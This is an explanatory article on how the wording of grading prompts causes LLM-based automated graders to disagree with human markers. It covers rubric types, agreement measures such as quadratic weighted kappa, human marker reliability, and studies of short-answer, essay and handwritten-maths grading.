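# How the wording of grading prompts causes automated graders to depart from human readings of a rubric

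## Rubrics, automated graders and measures of agreement

A rubric is a written set of criteria and levels for marking a piece of work. Teachers and examination boards write rubrics so that different graders give the same essay, proof or program similar marks, and so that students know what earns marks. Some teachers now use large language models to mark work with the same rubrics. A model used this way is an automated grader. The grading prompt is all the text it receives besides the student's work: the task, the rubric or a summary of it, any reference answer, the instructions and the output format.

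Automated graders often give different marks from human graders using the same rubric, and part of the difference comes from the prompt. The prompt's writer may drop a criterion, add an instruction to be strict that is not in the rubric, or summarize the rubric without its rule on partial credit, which is given for incomplete or partly wrong work that shows some of the required understanding. Estimating the prompt's effect requires a measure of how much two sets of marks differ, and some idea of how much human graders differ among themselves.

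### Analytic and holistic rubrics

*A review of rubric use in higher education* (Reddy and Andrade, 2010) gives the common definition of a rubric as a document that lists the criteria for an assignment and describes levels of quality from excellent to poor. With an analytic rubric, the grader scores each criterion separately and combines the scores. In the version in Western Michigan University's *Rubrics 101*, each level of each criterion carries points, and the grader adds up the points for the levels chosen. A holistic rubric describes levels of overall quality, and the grader picks the one that best fits the work.

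Suppose a physics question worth four marks asks how fast a ball is moving after a ten-metre fall. A student chooses the right equation and substitutes correctly, but makes an arithmetic error and omits the unit. An analytic rubric with two marks for method, one for the calculation and one for the unit gives this answer 2. A holistic rubric might describe a 3 as "sound, with minor errors" and a 2 as "some relevant physics", so the grader has to decide whether the two errors are minor. Guidance from Stony Brook University lists this as a weakness of holistic rubrics, since work that spans several levels has no single best description and the grader cannot weight one criterion above another.

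Splitting a judgement into parts seems to help people agree. Jönsson and Balan (2018), in *Analytic or Holistic*, randomly assigned 24 teachers to two ways of grading the same four pupils, who had each written four pieces in English as a foreign language. Thirteen teachers graded each piece as it arrived and used those grades to decide a final one. The other eleven read all the pieces at once and gave each pupil a single grade. Agreement on the final grade was 66 per cent in the first group and 46 per cent in the second. The sample is small, and the experiment concerns how teachers decide a term grade, so it supports analytic rubrics only by analogy.

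*A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability* (Meadows and Billington, 2005) points out that a stricter marking scheme can make marks more consistent but less valid, because a grader who follows it cannot reward a good answer that the scheme's writers did not foresee.

### One call to an automated grader

In a call, which is a single exchange with the model, a program sends the grading prompt and one student's answer, then reads the mark from the text the model returns. Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models*, had four models grade 1,200 exam answers, most of them a line or so of Linux commands. Their published prompt structure assigns the model the role of a "rigorous and concise examiner", then supplies course materials, the question, the student's answer and the maximum mark. The fuller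 of two versions also includes the rubric. The reply must consist of a grade, in steps of 0.05, followed by a justification. Because the model writes the grade before the visible justification, the justification is weak evidence of how the model arrived at the grade.

Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, ran three models over 761 psychology assignments from three UK universities and sent each assignment in a separate call, with no memory of any other. Human examiners, by contrast, attend standardisation meetings, see many scripts and can ask a colleague about an odd one. They also share marking conventions that the rubric does not state. The model lacks this context unless someone writes it into the prompt or the model picked up something similar in training.

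AI developers score the outputs of AI models in the same way. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe training that uses a weighted sum of criterion scores as the reward. *Autorubric* (2026) uses the same kind of per-criterion score for both evaluation and training.

### Measuring agreement

Let $h_i$ be the human mark for the $i$-th of $n$ pieces of work, and $m_i$ the machine's mark. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the gap, ignoring direction:

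$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |m_i - h_i|$$

Signed bias keeps the direction, so that a negative value means the machine marks lower than the humans:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (m_i - h_i)$$

A consistent tendency to mark lower or higher than others is a grader's severity, and signed bias is the simplest measure of it.

Neither formula allows for luck. If most answers deserve a 1, a machine that always returns 1 will look accurate. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) corrects for this by comparing the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement that chance would produce, and it counts large misses more heavily than small ones. For a scale with $K$ levels:

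$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}, \qquad D = \sum_{a,b} \left(\frac{a-b}{K-1}\right)^{2} N_{ab}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are levels of the scale, $N_{ab}$ is the number of answers to which the human gave level $a$ and the machine gave level $b$, and the squared term is the weight of each disagreement. The observed disagreement uses these counts. The chance disagreement replaces each one with the count expected if the machine had assigned the same marks at random, which is the human total for level $a$ times the machine total for level $b$, divided by $n$. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level.

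In an invented example, ten answers have human marks of 0, 1 or 2, and two machine graders, A and B, mark the same answers.

| Human mark | Answers | Marks from grader A | Marks from grader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1, 1, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 2 |

Grader A matches the human on 7 answers of 10 and is off by one level on the other three. On a three-level scale a one-level miss has weight 1/4, so the observed disagreement is 0.75. A gave two 0s, five 1s and three 2s. If those marks were assigned to the answers at random, they would produce on average 1.5 two-level misses, with weight 1 each, and 5 one-level misses, with weight 1/4 each. The chance disagreement is therefore 1.5 + 1.25 = 2.75, and QWK is 1 − 0.75/2.75 = 0.73.

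Grader B also matches on 7 of 10. Its MAE is 0.3, the same as A's, and its chance disagreement also happens to be 2.75, so its QWK is again 0.73. But A's misses partly cancel (two are too high and one too low, a bias of +0.1), while all of B's are one mark too low (a bias of −0.3). Over an exam of ten such questions, a typical student would lose about three marks under B. Someone who saw only the agreement figures would have no reason to prefer either grader.

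Two graders can have nearly the same QWK even when their average marks differ from the human average by different amounts. On the Cambridge assignments in the study by Corsi and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, each using the prompt selected for it, reached a QWK of 0.49 and 0.48. Claude's marks averaged 4.2 points below the human marks on a 100-point scale, and Gemini's averaged 1.1 below. Correlation is even less sensitive to such differences. If one grader gives every script exactly five marks fewer than another does, their marks still correlate perfectly. In the experiment by Jönsson and Balan, the teachers who gave a single overall grade put the pupils in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.94) but agreed on the grade itself less than half the time.

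Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues argue that a constant offset is easier to tolerate than a wrong ordering, because adding a fixed number to every mark removes the offset but cannot correct the ordering. This holds only if the offset is constant, and often it is not. A bias near zero can then be misleading too, since a grader may over-mark weak work and under-mark strong work by amounts that cancel in the average. Corsi and colleagues found this score compression in all three of their models.

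Averages can also hide errors concentrated in one kind of answer. In the Linux exam, the human graders gave full marks to about 557 of the 1,200 answers and zero to about 350, so only about a quarter received partial credit. An automated grader that misgraded all of the partial-credit answers could still match the humans exactly on about three-quarters of the exam's answers.

### How far human graders agree

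The human baseline is how far two human graders differ when they mark the same work independently. Researchers often quote figures from two studies of British university marking, both of which Meadows and Billington describe. Dracup (1997) compared first and second markers in a psychology degree and found correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 across compulsory units. The correlations varied more in the smaller optional units, where some sets of marks had no significant correlation. Laming (1990) studied pairs of examiners who marked university exam answers without seeing each other's marks, and found correlations of 0.47 to 0.72 in one year. In another year of the same examination, the correlations were 0.13 to 0.37, a result that Corsi and colleagues leave out when they cite Laming as a benchmark.

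Dracup found that averaging each student's marks over all units raised the correlation between first and second markers to 0.93. He concluded that degree classes were reliable enough even where single marks were not. However, comparisons with automated graders usually use marks for individual scripts, where human marks are noisiest.

Agreement between markers depends heavily on the subject. Meadows and Billington report correlations of 0.98 or higher for school mathematics papers in 1977 and usually 0.9 or above for university physics and electronic engineering, compared with an average of 0.44 for history honours scripts in a 1936 study. The marks that three instructors gave the Linux exam correlated at 0.95, helped by short answers and a rubric that listed common errors with the deduction for each. Comparing these figures requires some caution because a correlation also depends on how widely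 the quality of the scripts varies.

Graders also disagree with themselves. Jönsson and Balan cite a 1930 study in which 61 teachers marked the same history and geography answers twice, eleven weeks apart. On most assignments, only about a quarter of the teachers gave the same mark both times.

Disagreement between human markers limits how closely any machine can agree with them. Classical test theory, the most common statistical model of marking, treats a mark as a true score plus random error. If two markers' errors are independent and equally large, the correlation $r$ between their marks equals the share of the variation in marks that reflects real differences between scripts. A machine that recovered every true score would then correlate with either marker at $\sqrt{r}$, which is the rule Meadows and Billington give for the maximum validity of a test. This maximum is 0.69 when $r$ is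 0.47, 0.85 when $r$ is 0.72, and 0.96 when $r$ is 0.93. To exceed it, the machine would have to reproduce one marker's own errors. The same limit applies to QWK, which cannot exceed the ordinary correlation between the same marks.

A correlation of 0.65 between a machine and a single marker may be close to the best possible result in one course and well short of it in another, and we cannot tell which from figures for other exams. Corsi and colleagues had to take their human baseline from published studies because each of their assignments had only one agreed mark. A fairer comparison needs two human marks on each script that the machine grades, and the paired test described later uses this approach.

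### Where a disagreement can come from

Under the holistic rubric, a human might give 3 to the physics answer with the arithmetic slip and the missing unit, while the machine gives it 2. This one-mark gap has several possible causes.

The prompt may cause an automated grader to disagree with human graders, for example by telling it to penalise omissions when the rubric does not. Shan and Shao note that once a rubric becomes part of a prompt, its wording, its formatting and the required form of the output can all affect the score. To test whether the prompt is responsible, a researcher can change its text, keep the model and the student's answer the same, and see whether the mark changes.

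The model itself may also cause a disagreement, in which case another model given the same prompt would return a different score. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained one small model against rubrics with five different models as judge, and found that the choice of judge alone produced a substantial spread in scores. Random variation between calls is a smaller problem, at least at settings that suppress it. When Corsi and colleagues had each model mark 165 assignments five times, the repeated marks were almost identical.

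The two graders may also have read the student's work differently. If the unit appears in a sketch beside the answer, the human may credit it because the student seems to have meant it, while the machine grades only the final line. Someone who knows the student can more easily see student intent, which is what the student was evidently trying to say or do, as distinct from what the text literally states. Jönsson and Balan note that teachers may understand their own pupils even when the pupils express themselves poorly.

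Finally, the human mark may be unusual, and another human grader would have given a 2. Checking this requires a second human mark.

These causes overlap. An instruction to grade only what is written is part of the prompt, but it works by changing how the model reads the answer, and two models may respond to it differently. It is therefore rarely possible to tell from a single disagreement what caused it. Evidence about the prompt has to come mainly from comparisons that change the wording while keeping the model, the student work and the human marks fixed.

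## What a grading prompt states and what it leaves out

The effect of changing a grading prompt is easier to interpret if we know what each part of the prompt controls. Two published examples show how widely these prompts vary. Corsi and colleagues built a prompt for psychology assignments from fixed blocks of text that they could include or omit. In *When LLMs Help*, Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) wrote one for a university course on economics and computing in which students write mathematical proofs, and used it with OpenAI's o3-mini.

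### The parts of a grading prompt

Most prompts open with a role, which indicates whose standard applies. The model is an "experienced" examiner from a named university in the psychology prompt and a "grading assistant" in the proof prompt. The psychology prompt specifies undergraduate work but not the year of study, although examiners may expect more of a final-year student than of a first-year. Adding an adjective such as "strict" to the role can also affect how severely the model grades.

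The task sets out what the student had to do and the scale for the mark. In the psychology prompt, it is one sentence asking for a mark on the institution's 0–100 scale, and no block contains the essay question. "Engagement with the question" is one of the seven Cambridge criteria, so the model can judge that criterion only if the question appears in the student's file or is obvious from the essay. The proof prompt, by contrast, includes the full problem.

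The rubric determines which qualities earn marks. Corsi and colleagues tried prompts with no rubric, a condensed rubric, and the institution's full published criteria. The condensed rubric for Cambridge describes each degree class in one line, such as "basic knowledge only, serious deficiencies" for a Third, then names the seven criteria without weights. A model given only this version has to supply its own weights for criteria such as originality and the use of sources. The proof rubric is more specific, assigning 8, 6.5, 5, 3, 1 or 0 points to six levels of solution quality and up to 2 more points for the quality of the writing.

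A reference answer gives the model something to check the student's work against, but the prompt's writer has to decide how far a correct answer may differ from it. Mahinpei and colleagues include the instructor's solution in their prompt and state twice that the student's proof need not match it.

A partial-credit rule sets how many marks an answer loses for an error or a gap. Under AQA's *AS and A-level Chemistry*, a set of instructions to examiners from an English exam board, an arithmetic slip normally loses only one mark, and correct working can usually earn marks even when the final answer is wrong. Cambridge International, another board, has a related rule called "error carried forward", under which later steps earn marks if they are correct given the earlier mistake, where the mark scheme allows it. The proof rubric includes partial credit in its levels, so a proof with "significant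 and concrete partial progress" gets 5 points out of 8. The psychology prompt has no explicit rule. One version has the model judge each criterion and "synthesise these judgements into a single overall mark", which leaves open whether good use of sources can make up for a weak argument.

Some prompts also give an expected distribution of marks. For Nottingham, Corsi and colleagues could include a block reporting that about 9 per cent of a sample of earlier submissions received Firsts, 50 per cent upper seconds, 38 per cent lower seconds and 3 per cent Thirds, with no fails. This encourages the model to mark each essay relative to a cohort, whereas many rubrics are meant to measure work against fixed standards. Pearson (2024), another exam board, instructs examiners to follow the mark scheme, not their own perception of where the grade boundaries lie. A distribution may correct a model that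 is too severe on average, but it could also pull down the marks of an unusually strong year. The Nottingham figures also come from students who volunteered their work, so they may not represent the whole class.

The order of reasoning determines whether the grader builds the mark from separate judgements or starts from an overall one. In one version of the psychology prompt, the model assesses each criterion before choosing a mark. In another, it chooses a degree class, weighs the strongest evidence for and against that class, and then picks a mark within it. AQA's examiners follow a third order for longer answers. They start at the lowest level of the mark scheme and move up for as long as the answer meets each level's description. If the answer matches parts of several levels, they choose the level that fits best.

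Finally, the output format limits which marks are possible. The proof prompt requires exactly one level per category, so a proof that falls between the 8-point and 6.5-point descriptions must receive one of those two marks. The format can also include a confidence rating. Corsi and colleagues requested one with every mark, but found the ratings uninformative and left them out of their analysis.

### Why written criteria do not settle a mark

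A teacher could write every one of these parts carefully and still leave some marks undecided. Sadler (2009) argues in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* that no fixed list of criteria, combined by a fixed rule, can produce the right grade for every piece of open-ended work. He calls this indeterminacy and distinguishes it from ambiguity, which more information can clear up. Indeterminacy is a defect of the method and remains even when the criteria are clear.

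Sadler argues that any rubric short enough to use omits most of the qualities that could matter, and that some essays will be unusually good or bad because of a quality it omits. He once assembled more than 50 criteria for written work from published lists, while a typical rubric has between 6 and 12. He proposes that a list is sufficient only if nobody can find an outstanding piece of work that fails to excel on some criterion, or a mediocre piece that is strong on all of them.

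Listed criteria such as "coherence" take their meaning from context. Different teachers interpret them differently, and the same teacher interprets them differently from one assignment to the next. Sadler adds that experienced graders recognise some qualities they may be unable to put into words. If he is right, nobody can write those qualities into a prompt, although marked examples might convey some of them.

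Even if graders agreed on every criterion, they would still have to combine their judgements into a grade. Adding up scores lets strength on one criterion compensate for weakness on another. Sadler suspects that graders often apply thresholds instead, so that good presentation cannot make up for barely addressing the task. Graders may also respond to particular combinations of qualities, and six criteria make 15 possible pairs.

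Sadler's evidence is mostly conversations with academics, and he does not count how often each problem occurs. Teachers told him that they sometimes decide on an overall grade first, then adjust the scores on the separate criteria until the total matches it. When they do this, their marks do not come from the rubric's procedure, so an automated grader that followed the procedure exactly could disagree with them for that reason alone.

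Corsi and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Bloxham and colleagues as finding that even experienced assessors interpret and apply assessment criteria differently.

Sadler limits his argument to tasks with no single correct answer, such as essays, design projects and performances. It doesn't directly apply to a three-mark science question, where a teacher can list most of the acceptable ideas. Gaps in that kind of rubric are mainly ambiguities, and a few more sentences may close them. Proofs fall in between, because a grader can check the logic but has to judge how much detail is enough. Sadler also doesn't think the older, holistic way of grading is sound as it stands. He lists its known faults, including that one script can influence the mark given to the next.

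### How human teams fill the gap

Exam boards supplement the mark scheme with training and supervision. Before marking real answers, an AQA chemistry examiner must mark at least ten training answers to each question, study the lead examiner's comments on a set of standard answers, and discuss the results with a team leader. According to *Which is better one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers*, a Cambridge Assessment article, senior examiners also check markers during marking by placing scripts they have already marked at random intervals among each marker's scripts. The marker does not know which ones they are. AQA and Pearson both require examiners who are unsure how to apply the scheme to ask their team leader.

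Examiners also follow marking conventions that a board may keep in a separate document from a question's mark scheme. AQA's general instructions contain several. If a student lists more answers than the question asked for, each wrong answer cancels a right one, which AQA states as "right + wrong = wrong". An answer that uses the word "it" earns credit only when it is clear what "it" refers to. A phonetic spelling of a scientific term is acceptable unless it could be confused with another term or the question requires formal chemical names. A teacher who copies only one question's mark scheme into a prompt leaves out all of these rules.

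Other conventions are unwritten. Teaching assistants on the proof course knew which logical steps students could skip, but the model sometimes marked students down for skipping them. In *A study of hard-to-mark responses*, conducted for Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, Morin, Black and colleagues watched groups of senior examiners discuss difficult answers. They concluded that the principal examiner in English language had to "embody" the marking standard because the written scheme left so much open.

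A model called afresh for each script has none of this unless the prompt supplies a substitute, and Corsi and colleagues deliberately supplied no marked examples. Exam boards differ in their marking conventions, so a model that picked up conventions in training may apply the wrong ones unless the prompt specifies which to use. Pearson tells its examiners not to penalise omissions, whereas Cambridge International has an abbreviation, "e.e.o.o.", for taking off marks for each error or omission.

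### One answer under three readings

Suppose a science teacher asks, "Why does dye spread faster in hot water?" The rubric gives one point for naming particles, one for linking heat to their speed, and one for linking their speed to the spreading. The expected answer, as in the Royal Society of Chemistry's *Structure strips* worksheet for pupils aged 11 to 14, is that diffusion is quicker at higher temperatures because the particles move faster. A student writes, "the hot water moves more so the colour goes everywhere quicker".

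| Reading | Sentence in the prompt that would select it | Points awarded | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | "Award a point only if the answer states it explicitly in the terms of the rubric." | None | 0 |
| Charitable | "Credit ideas expressed in everyday words, but do not credit an idea that the answer never mentions." | Heat to speed, speed to spreading | 2 |
| Over-charitable | "If the answer suggests that the student understands the topic, assume that they know the steps they left out." | All three | 3 |

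A literal grader awards no points because the student never mentions particles or their speed. A charitable grader reads "moves more" as a child's way of saying "moves faster" and takes "so" to express cause and effect. This grader withholds the first point because the student doesn't mention particles, but awards the other two. An over-charitable grader assumes that "water" means "water particles", which is a much larger assumption because a student who thinks of water as a continuous substance could have written the same sentence.

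The rubric does not settle which reading is right, and real mark schemes show how specific the missing information can be. The *C2.4.1 Mark Scheme* (2017), a chemistry scheme on a school website, gives a mark in a question about reaction rates for saying that particles "move faster", but instructs examiners to ignore "move about more". A scheme on Physics and Maths Tutor, a revision website, contains nearly the same ruling. AQA uses "ignore" to mean that the words earn nothing but do not cancel a correct answer. If the teacher adopted this ruling for the dye question, the mark under the charitable reading would fall from 2 to 1.

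A general instruction to be charitable would not produce that result, and an instruction to be literal would probably miss the remaining point. The scheme on Physics and Maths Tutor also gives a student who has earned nothing else one mark out of two for simply stating that the reaction is faster, a fallback that would be hard to guess. An automated grader can reproduce marks like these only if the prompt includes the individual rulings.

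Human examiners disagree over the same kind of choice. Morin and colleagues separate small inferential leaps, which resemble the charitable reading of the dye answer, from large ones, which resemble the over-charitable reading. In an example of a small leap, some examiners accepted "mindset" as a substitute for "psychological effects" in a biology answer, and others did not. In an example of a large leap, a student comparing a diabetic man with a healthy one wrote that glycogen levels "would be a lot lower for the healthy man". Some examiners assumed that the student had left out "than" after "lower", which reverses the meaning and makes the answer correct. Their colleagues described this sort of marking as "doing a lot of work on behalf of the candidate".

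### Four kinds of failure

The simplest failure occurs when the prompt omits a convention that human graders share. A teacher's colleagues may all know that "moves more" does not count as "moves faster", but if the prompt leaves this out, the model's decision on that answer is a guess. Writing the convention down fixes the problem, and Mahinpei and colleagues recommend that grading tools make such rules explicit and editable. However, experienced graders may not notice a rule they have followed for years until a model breaks it.

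A vague word causes a different problem, because the prompt contains an instruction but it can reasonably be read in several ways. In the proof rubric, a solution with "minor (but non-trivial)" issues in its logical flow gets 6.5 points instead of 8. The rubric for writing quality also uses "minor", but there minor typos and calculation mistakes lose no points as long as the logic remains easy to follow. A grader has to decide how minor an issue must be to lose no points, and how serious it can become before the solution drops to the 5-point level. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that this line between minor and major errors is a likely reason for the model's harsher marks. In the dye question, a rule to overlook "minor errors of terminology" would be just as unclear, since writing "water" for "water particles" might be a slip of terminology or the misunderstanding the question is meant to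 detect.

Conflicting instructions leave the model to choose which one to follow. Suppose the dye prompt awards one point per idea but also reserves full marks for "a complete scientific explanation". A student who expresses all three ideas in plain language would earn 3 points under the first instruction and perhaps 2 under the second. Such conflicts can arise when someone pastes in a rubric and then adds their own instructions, such as to grade strictly. The Nottingham psychology prompt contains a milder tension. It includes a statement that no earlier submission in the sample failed, followed by an optional instruction to use the full range of marks "where the evidence warrants it". The two are compatible, but they do not specify how bad an essay must be to fail.

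The last failure is to treat the reference answer as the only right answer. Suppose the teacher's model answer explains that hot water particles have more energy and hit the dye particles more often. Another student writes that the dye's own particles speed up when warm and so spread out sooner. This answer earns all three points, but a grader who compares it with the reference may mark it down because it never mentions energy or collisions. AQA guards against this in longer answers by requiring its examiners to credit valid chemistry that the scheme does not list.

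Better wording may not stop automated graders from penalizing a different approach. The proof prompt states twice that a student's solution need not match the instructor's, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that o3-mini sometimes gave lower marks to proofs that took a significantly different approach. Their evidence comes from 30 submissions to one course, which selected the model in early 2025, so newer models may follow the instruction more reliably.

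### Whether the fault lies in the rubric

Several of these failures may simply be faults of the rubric that would cause trouble for human graders too. Morin and colleagues provide good evidence that experienced examiners have the same difficulties. They had examiners discuss 64 biology answers and 56 English language answers, most of them chosen because markers had disagreed. An imprecise mark scheme was at least partly responsible for the disagreement in 15 of the biology answers and 48 of the English ones. In 51 of the biology answers, examiners could not be sure what the student meant. These proportions do not apply to ordinary scripts, since the sample came from exams that schools had sent back for review.

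Some individual cases closely match the failures above. One biology student correctly named two features of fungal cells and then added two incorrect ones. The scheme had no rule for this, so some examiners ignored the errors while others deducted a mark. AQA's "right + wrong = wrong" rule would have settled this. In English language, the top band description required an answer "consistently focused on the question", while the general guidance encouraged examiners to ignore irrelevant material. Examiners weighted the two instructions differently.

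The reply is therefore largely correct for vague words and for contradictions already in the rubric. It is weaker for missing conventions, because a rubric that omits a rule every grader on the course knows works for those graders and becomes incomplete only when someone gives it to an outsider. It is weaker still for contradictions that the prompt's writer adds, and for a model that relies on the reference answer despite instructions not to.

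A vague rubric could produce scattered marks from a team of human graders but a consistent bias from a model. Human graders tend to interpret vague wording in different ways, and Morin and colleagues note that the mental shortcuts they observed were unlikely to affect all examiners alike. Corsi and colleagues found that a model's marks changed little when they repeated the grading, so a single model may interpret a vague word in nearly the same way on every script.

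One way to tell whether a fault lies in the prompt or the model is to give the whole prompt to competent graders from outside the course. If they also give the dye answer 0 while the regular teachers give it 2, the prompt is missing something that the regular teachers know.

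## Comparisons of human and machine marks under a fixed prompt

A common way to evaluate an automated grader is to use one prompt on every piece of work and compare the marks with human marks. Such comparisons cover thousands of answers and show which kinds of work models grade well. They show less about how the prompt's wording affects the marks, because the wording stays the same throughout.

### Short answers

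*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) pooled 890 results from eight studies of short-answer marking, all of which used the same public set of schoolchildren's answers to five science questions and five reading questions. Each result is the quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) between human marks and the marks of one version of a model on one question.

Agreement was lower on the reading questions than on the science questions, which depend less on interpreting what a child meant. Larger models did slightly better. The models did no better on questions where human graders agreed closely than on questions where they disagreed. The biggest difference was between decoders and encoders. Decoders, such as GPT-4, generate text one piece at a time. Encoders, such as BERT, take in a whole passage at once and can be trained to output a score. Agreement with human graders was about 0.37 lower for decoders,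 although Hardy advises readers to trust the direction of these estimates but not their size.

This gap may be due more to training than to the type of model. All the results for BERT and similar encoders came from models further trained on marked answers, of which the data set has more than a thousand per question. Most of the decoder results came from prompting alone. Hardy's analysis includes a term for the training method, but it has no prompted encoders to help separate the two explanations. A model trained on marked answers can learn the graders' conventions from examples, while a prompted model needs someone to have written them down.

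None of the factors in the analysis describes the prompt itself, such as whether it contained the full rubric. The closest evidence is that, on several questions, results varied more between studies and training methods than between models. Hardy infers from this that choices about data, training and prompting can matter more than a model's design. Hardy also excluded 65 of the 75 papers that used these answers, because they did not report QWK or did not cover all ten questions, and suspects that many had left out poor results.

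One reading question asked for one trait of a character called Rose and a supporting detail from the story, each worth a point. Human graders agreed almost perfectly (a QWK of 0.97), while GPT-4 reached only about 0.50. Some pupils wrote that Rose was "frustrated" or "helping", which describe a passing emotion and an action. In Hardy's own trials, models often accepted these as character traits. This mistake can turn a 0 into a 2, because the rubric gives no credit for the detail unless the trait is acceptable.

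Hardy then gave the models fuller instructions on this point, the whole passage, and a request to reason before marking, and saw little change. These trials were informal and Hardy gives no figures for them, but they suggest that a clearer prompt would not have removed every disagreement, at least with models of that period.

### Essays

*LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with human graders on 5,269 essays. School pupils wrote persuasive letters and short stories, and undergraduates learning English wrote the rest. The prompt contained the essay question, the rubric and the range of marks, and asked for a score followed by an explanation. On the school essays, two human graders agreed with each other at a QWK of 0.72, but no model exceeded 0.30 with either grader. On the undergraduate essays, which have only one set of human marks,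 the best model reached 0.34.

The models ranked essays better than these figures suggest. Llama 3's marks for the letters had a QWK of 0.30 with the first grader's marks but a correlation of 0.57. Part of the disagreement therefore came from the model and the grader using the scale differently.

The models generally marked weak essays too high and strong essays too low, a pattern called score compression. Some of this would happen with any second grader. Human marks contain error, so the essays that one grader marked lowest include some that were marked too low by chance, and another grader will tend to mark those higher. If two graders' marks correlate at 0.72 and have the same spread, essays that the first grader puts two points below average will be about 1.4 points below average for the second. However, most of the models also put an unusually large share of their marks near the middle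 of the scale, which this effect cannot explain.

Mathew and colleagues read the essays with the largest gaps between human and machine marks. Among these, the models over-marked short, undeveloped essays that addressed the question, and under-marked long, well-developed essays with small errors in spelling or grammar. Every essay that the human graders gave full marks contained at least one error that a language checker could detect.

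The second pattern matters more for the persuasive letters because their rubric does not mention spelling. It separates the levels by how well the writer develops reasons, along with organisation, fluency and awareness of the audience, so a model that deducts marks for spelling is applying a criterion that is not in the rubric. The rubric for the stories awards up to 3 of 12 points for conventions such as spelling and punctuation, so some deductions there may be correct. Mathew and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot test whether human graders are more tolerant of small errors. The factorial experiment described later examines a similar question by regressing marks on language features.

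The models' marks were consistent with their own feedback, which criticized low-scoring essays more and praised high-scoring ones more. This is weak evidence about how the models arrived at the marks, because they again gave the score before the explanation, and a grader can also apply the wrong standard consistently.

Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment*, found even lower agreement. They had five models each mark 67 Italian essays three times. In the essays, students on a master's course in psychology proposed projects to improve well-being. The QWK between the human marks and the average of each model's three marks ranged from −0.04 to 0.02, which is no better than chance.

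Averaging reduces random variation between calls, but three runs were probably too few here. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how consistently repeated markings rank the same essays. For total marks it never exceeded 0.42, and three unrelated rankings would give about 0.33 on average. One reason may be that the models gave nearly every essay a similar mark, so a random change of one point could reorder them. Gaggioli and colleagues also set the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0.25, whereas Corsi and colleagues set it to 0 and got almost identical marks on repetition.

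The human marks covered a narrow range too, with half of them between 25 and 28 out of 30. DeepSeek had the smallest MAE of the five models, at about 1.7 points, but its marks barely correlated with the human ones. Its average mark was exactly 27, the human median, for at least half of the essays. A grader that gave every essay 27 would probably have had a similar MAE. We also don't know how closely the two human graders agreed, because nobody recorded which of them gave which marks.

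The prompt also differed from the human graders' rubric. For coherence, the rubric has a single level for 5 to 8 points, which the prompt splits into two with new descriptions. The prompt also adds qualities that should raise the mark, including references to scientific literature and attention to ethics, and an instruction to be neither too harsh nor too lenient. Gaggioli and colleagues did not test a prompt with the original rubric, so their results cannot show how much these changes affected the marks.

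Agreement between models and human markers can be low simply because the human marks are inconsistent. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had five models mark several kinds of undergraduate physics work. Rank correlations with human marks were 0.61 to 0.69 for exam questions, whose answers came from older GPT models, and 0.84 to 0.91 for scientific plots. The correlations were close to zero for essays, but five human markers also disagreed about which essays were better, with an average rank correlation of only 0.05 between pairs of them. The low agreement on essays is therefore not evidence that the models judged them badly.

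### Handwritten mathematics

In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs*, Levine, Aenlle and colleagues (2026) measured agreement and also looked for the cause of each error. Three models marked 600 photographed solutions to five questions from two university courses, numerical methods and dynamics. Each rubric had five to nine items, and the instructors had marked every solution on the same items. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, matched the instructors on 89 to 99 per cent of items, depending on the question.

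The prompt asked the model to transcribe and assess the student's work in the same call, so its output showed how it had read the work. Levine and colleagues examined this output for each disagreement. They counted a transcription error if the model had missed, invented or miscopied part of the solution, and a rubric error if it had read the work correctly but misapplied a rubric item.

Transcription reportedly caused 87 per cent of Gemini's errors, but this figure appears to be a simple average over the five questions. Most of the errors came from two exam questions, where transcription's share was 71 and 75 per cent. Giving every error equal weight lowers the overall share to roughly 75 per cent, which still makes transcription the main cause by a wide margin.

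GPT-5.1 was an exception on one question, where 76 per cent of its errors were rubric errors. The rubric accepted either a particular vector or its negative, and the model sometimes failed to recognise a student's answer as the negative. The other two models handled this rule consistently under the same prompt, which suggests that the model caused these errors rather than the prompt's wording.

The percentages make the two kinds of error look more distinct than they are. Some of the text that models invented resembled the reference solution. Levine and colleagues count this as a transcription error, but including the reference solution in the prompt may have helped cause it. Running the same photographs without the reference solution would test this. Human graders could often work out what a blurred line was meant to be, so some transcription errors are partly failures to infer what the student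 meant. Giving the model an accurate typed copy of each student's solution would show how many errors remain when it doesn't have to read handwriting.

Schaus and Ronval (2026), in *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, also found close agreement on handwritten mathematics. Across 1,752 scripts from a Belgian entrance exam for engineering students, Gemini 3.8 Flash's marks correlated with the human marks at 0.92 to 0.97. They first rewrote the instructors' rubrics as separate criteria that could only add points, adjusting them on at most five sample scripts per question. They prompted the model to accept equivalent methods and ignore crossed-out work. The model judged whether each criterion was met, and a program added up the points. This careful prompt may be one reason for the high agreement, but comparing it with the original rubrics was not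 one of their research questions.

### What a single prompt leaves open

When a study that uses only one prompt finds low agreement, the cause could be the prompt, the model, the input or the human marks. Reading individual errors can narrow this down, as it did for the handwritten solutions. But when a model misapplies a criterion, its output rarely shows whether a better-worded prompt would have helped.

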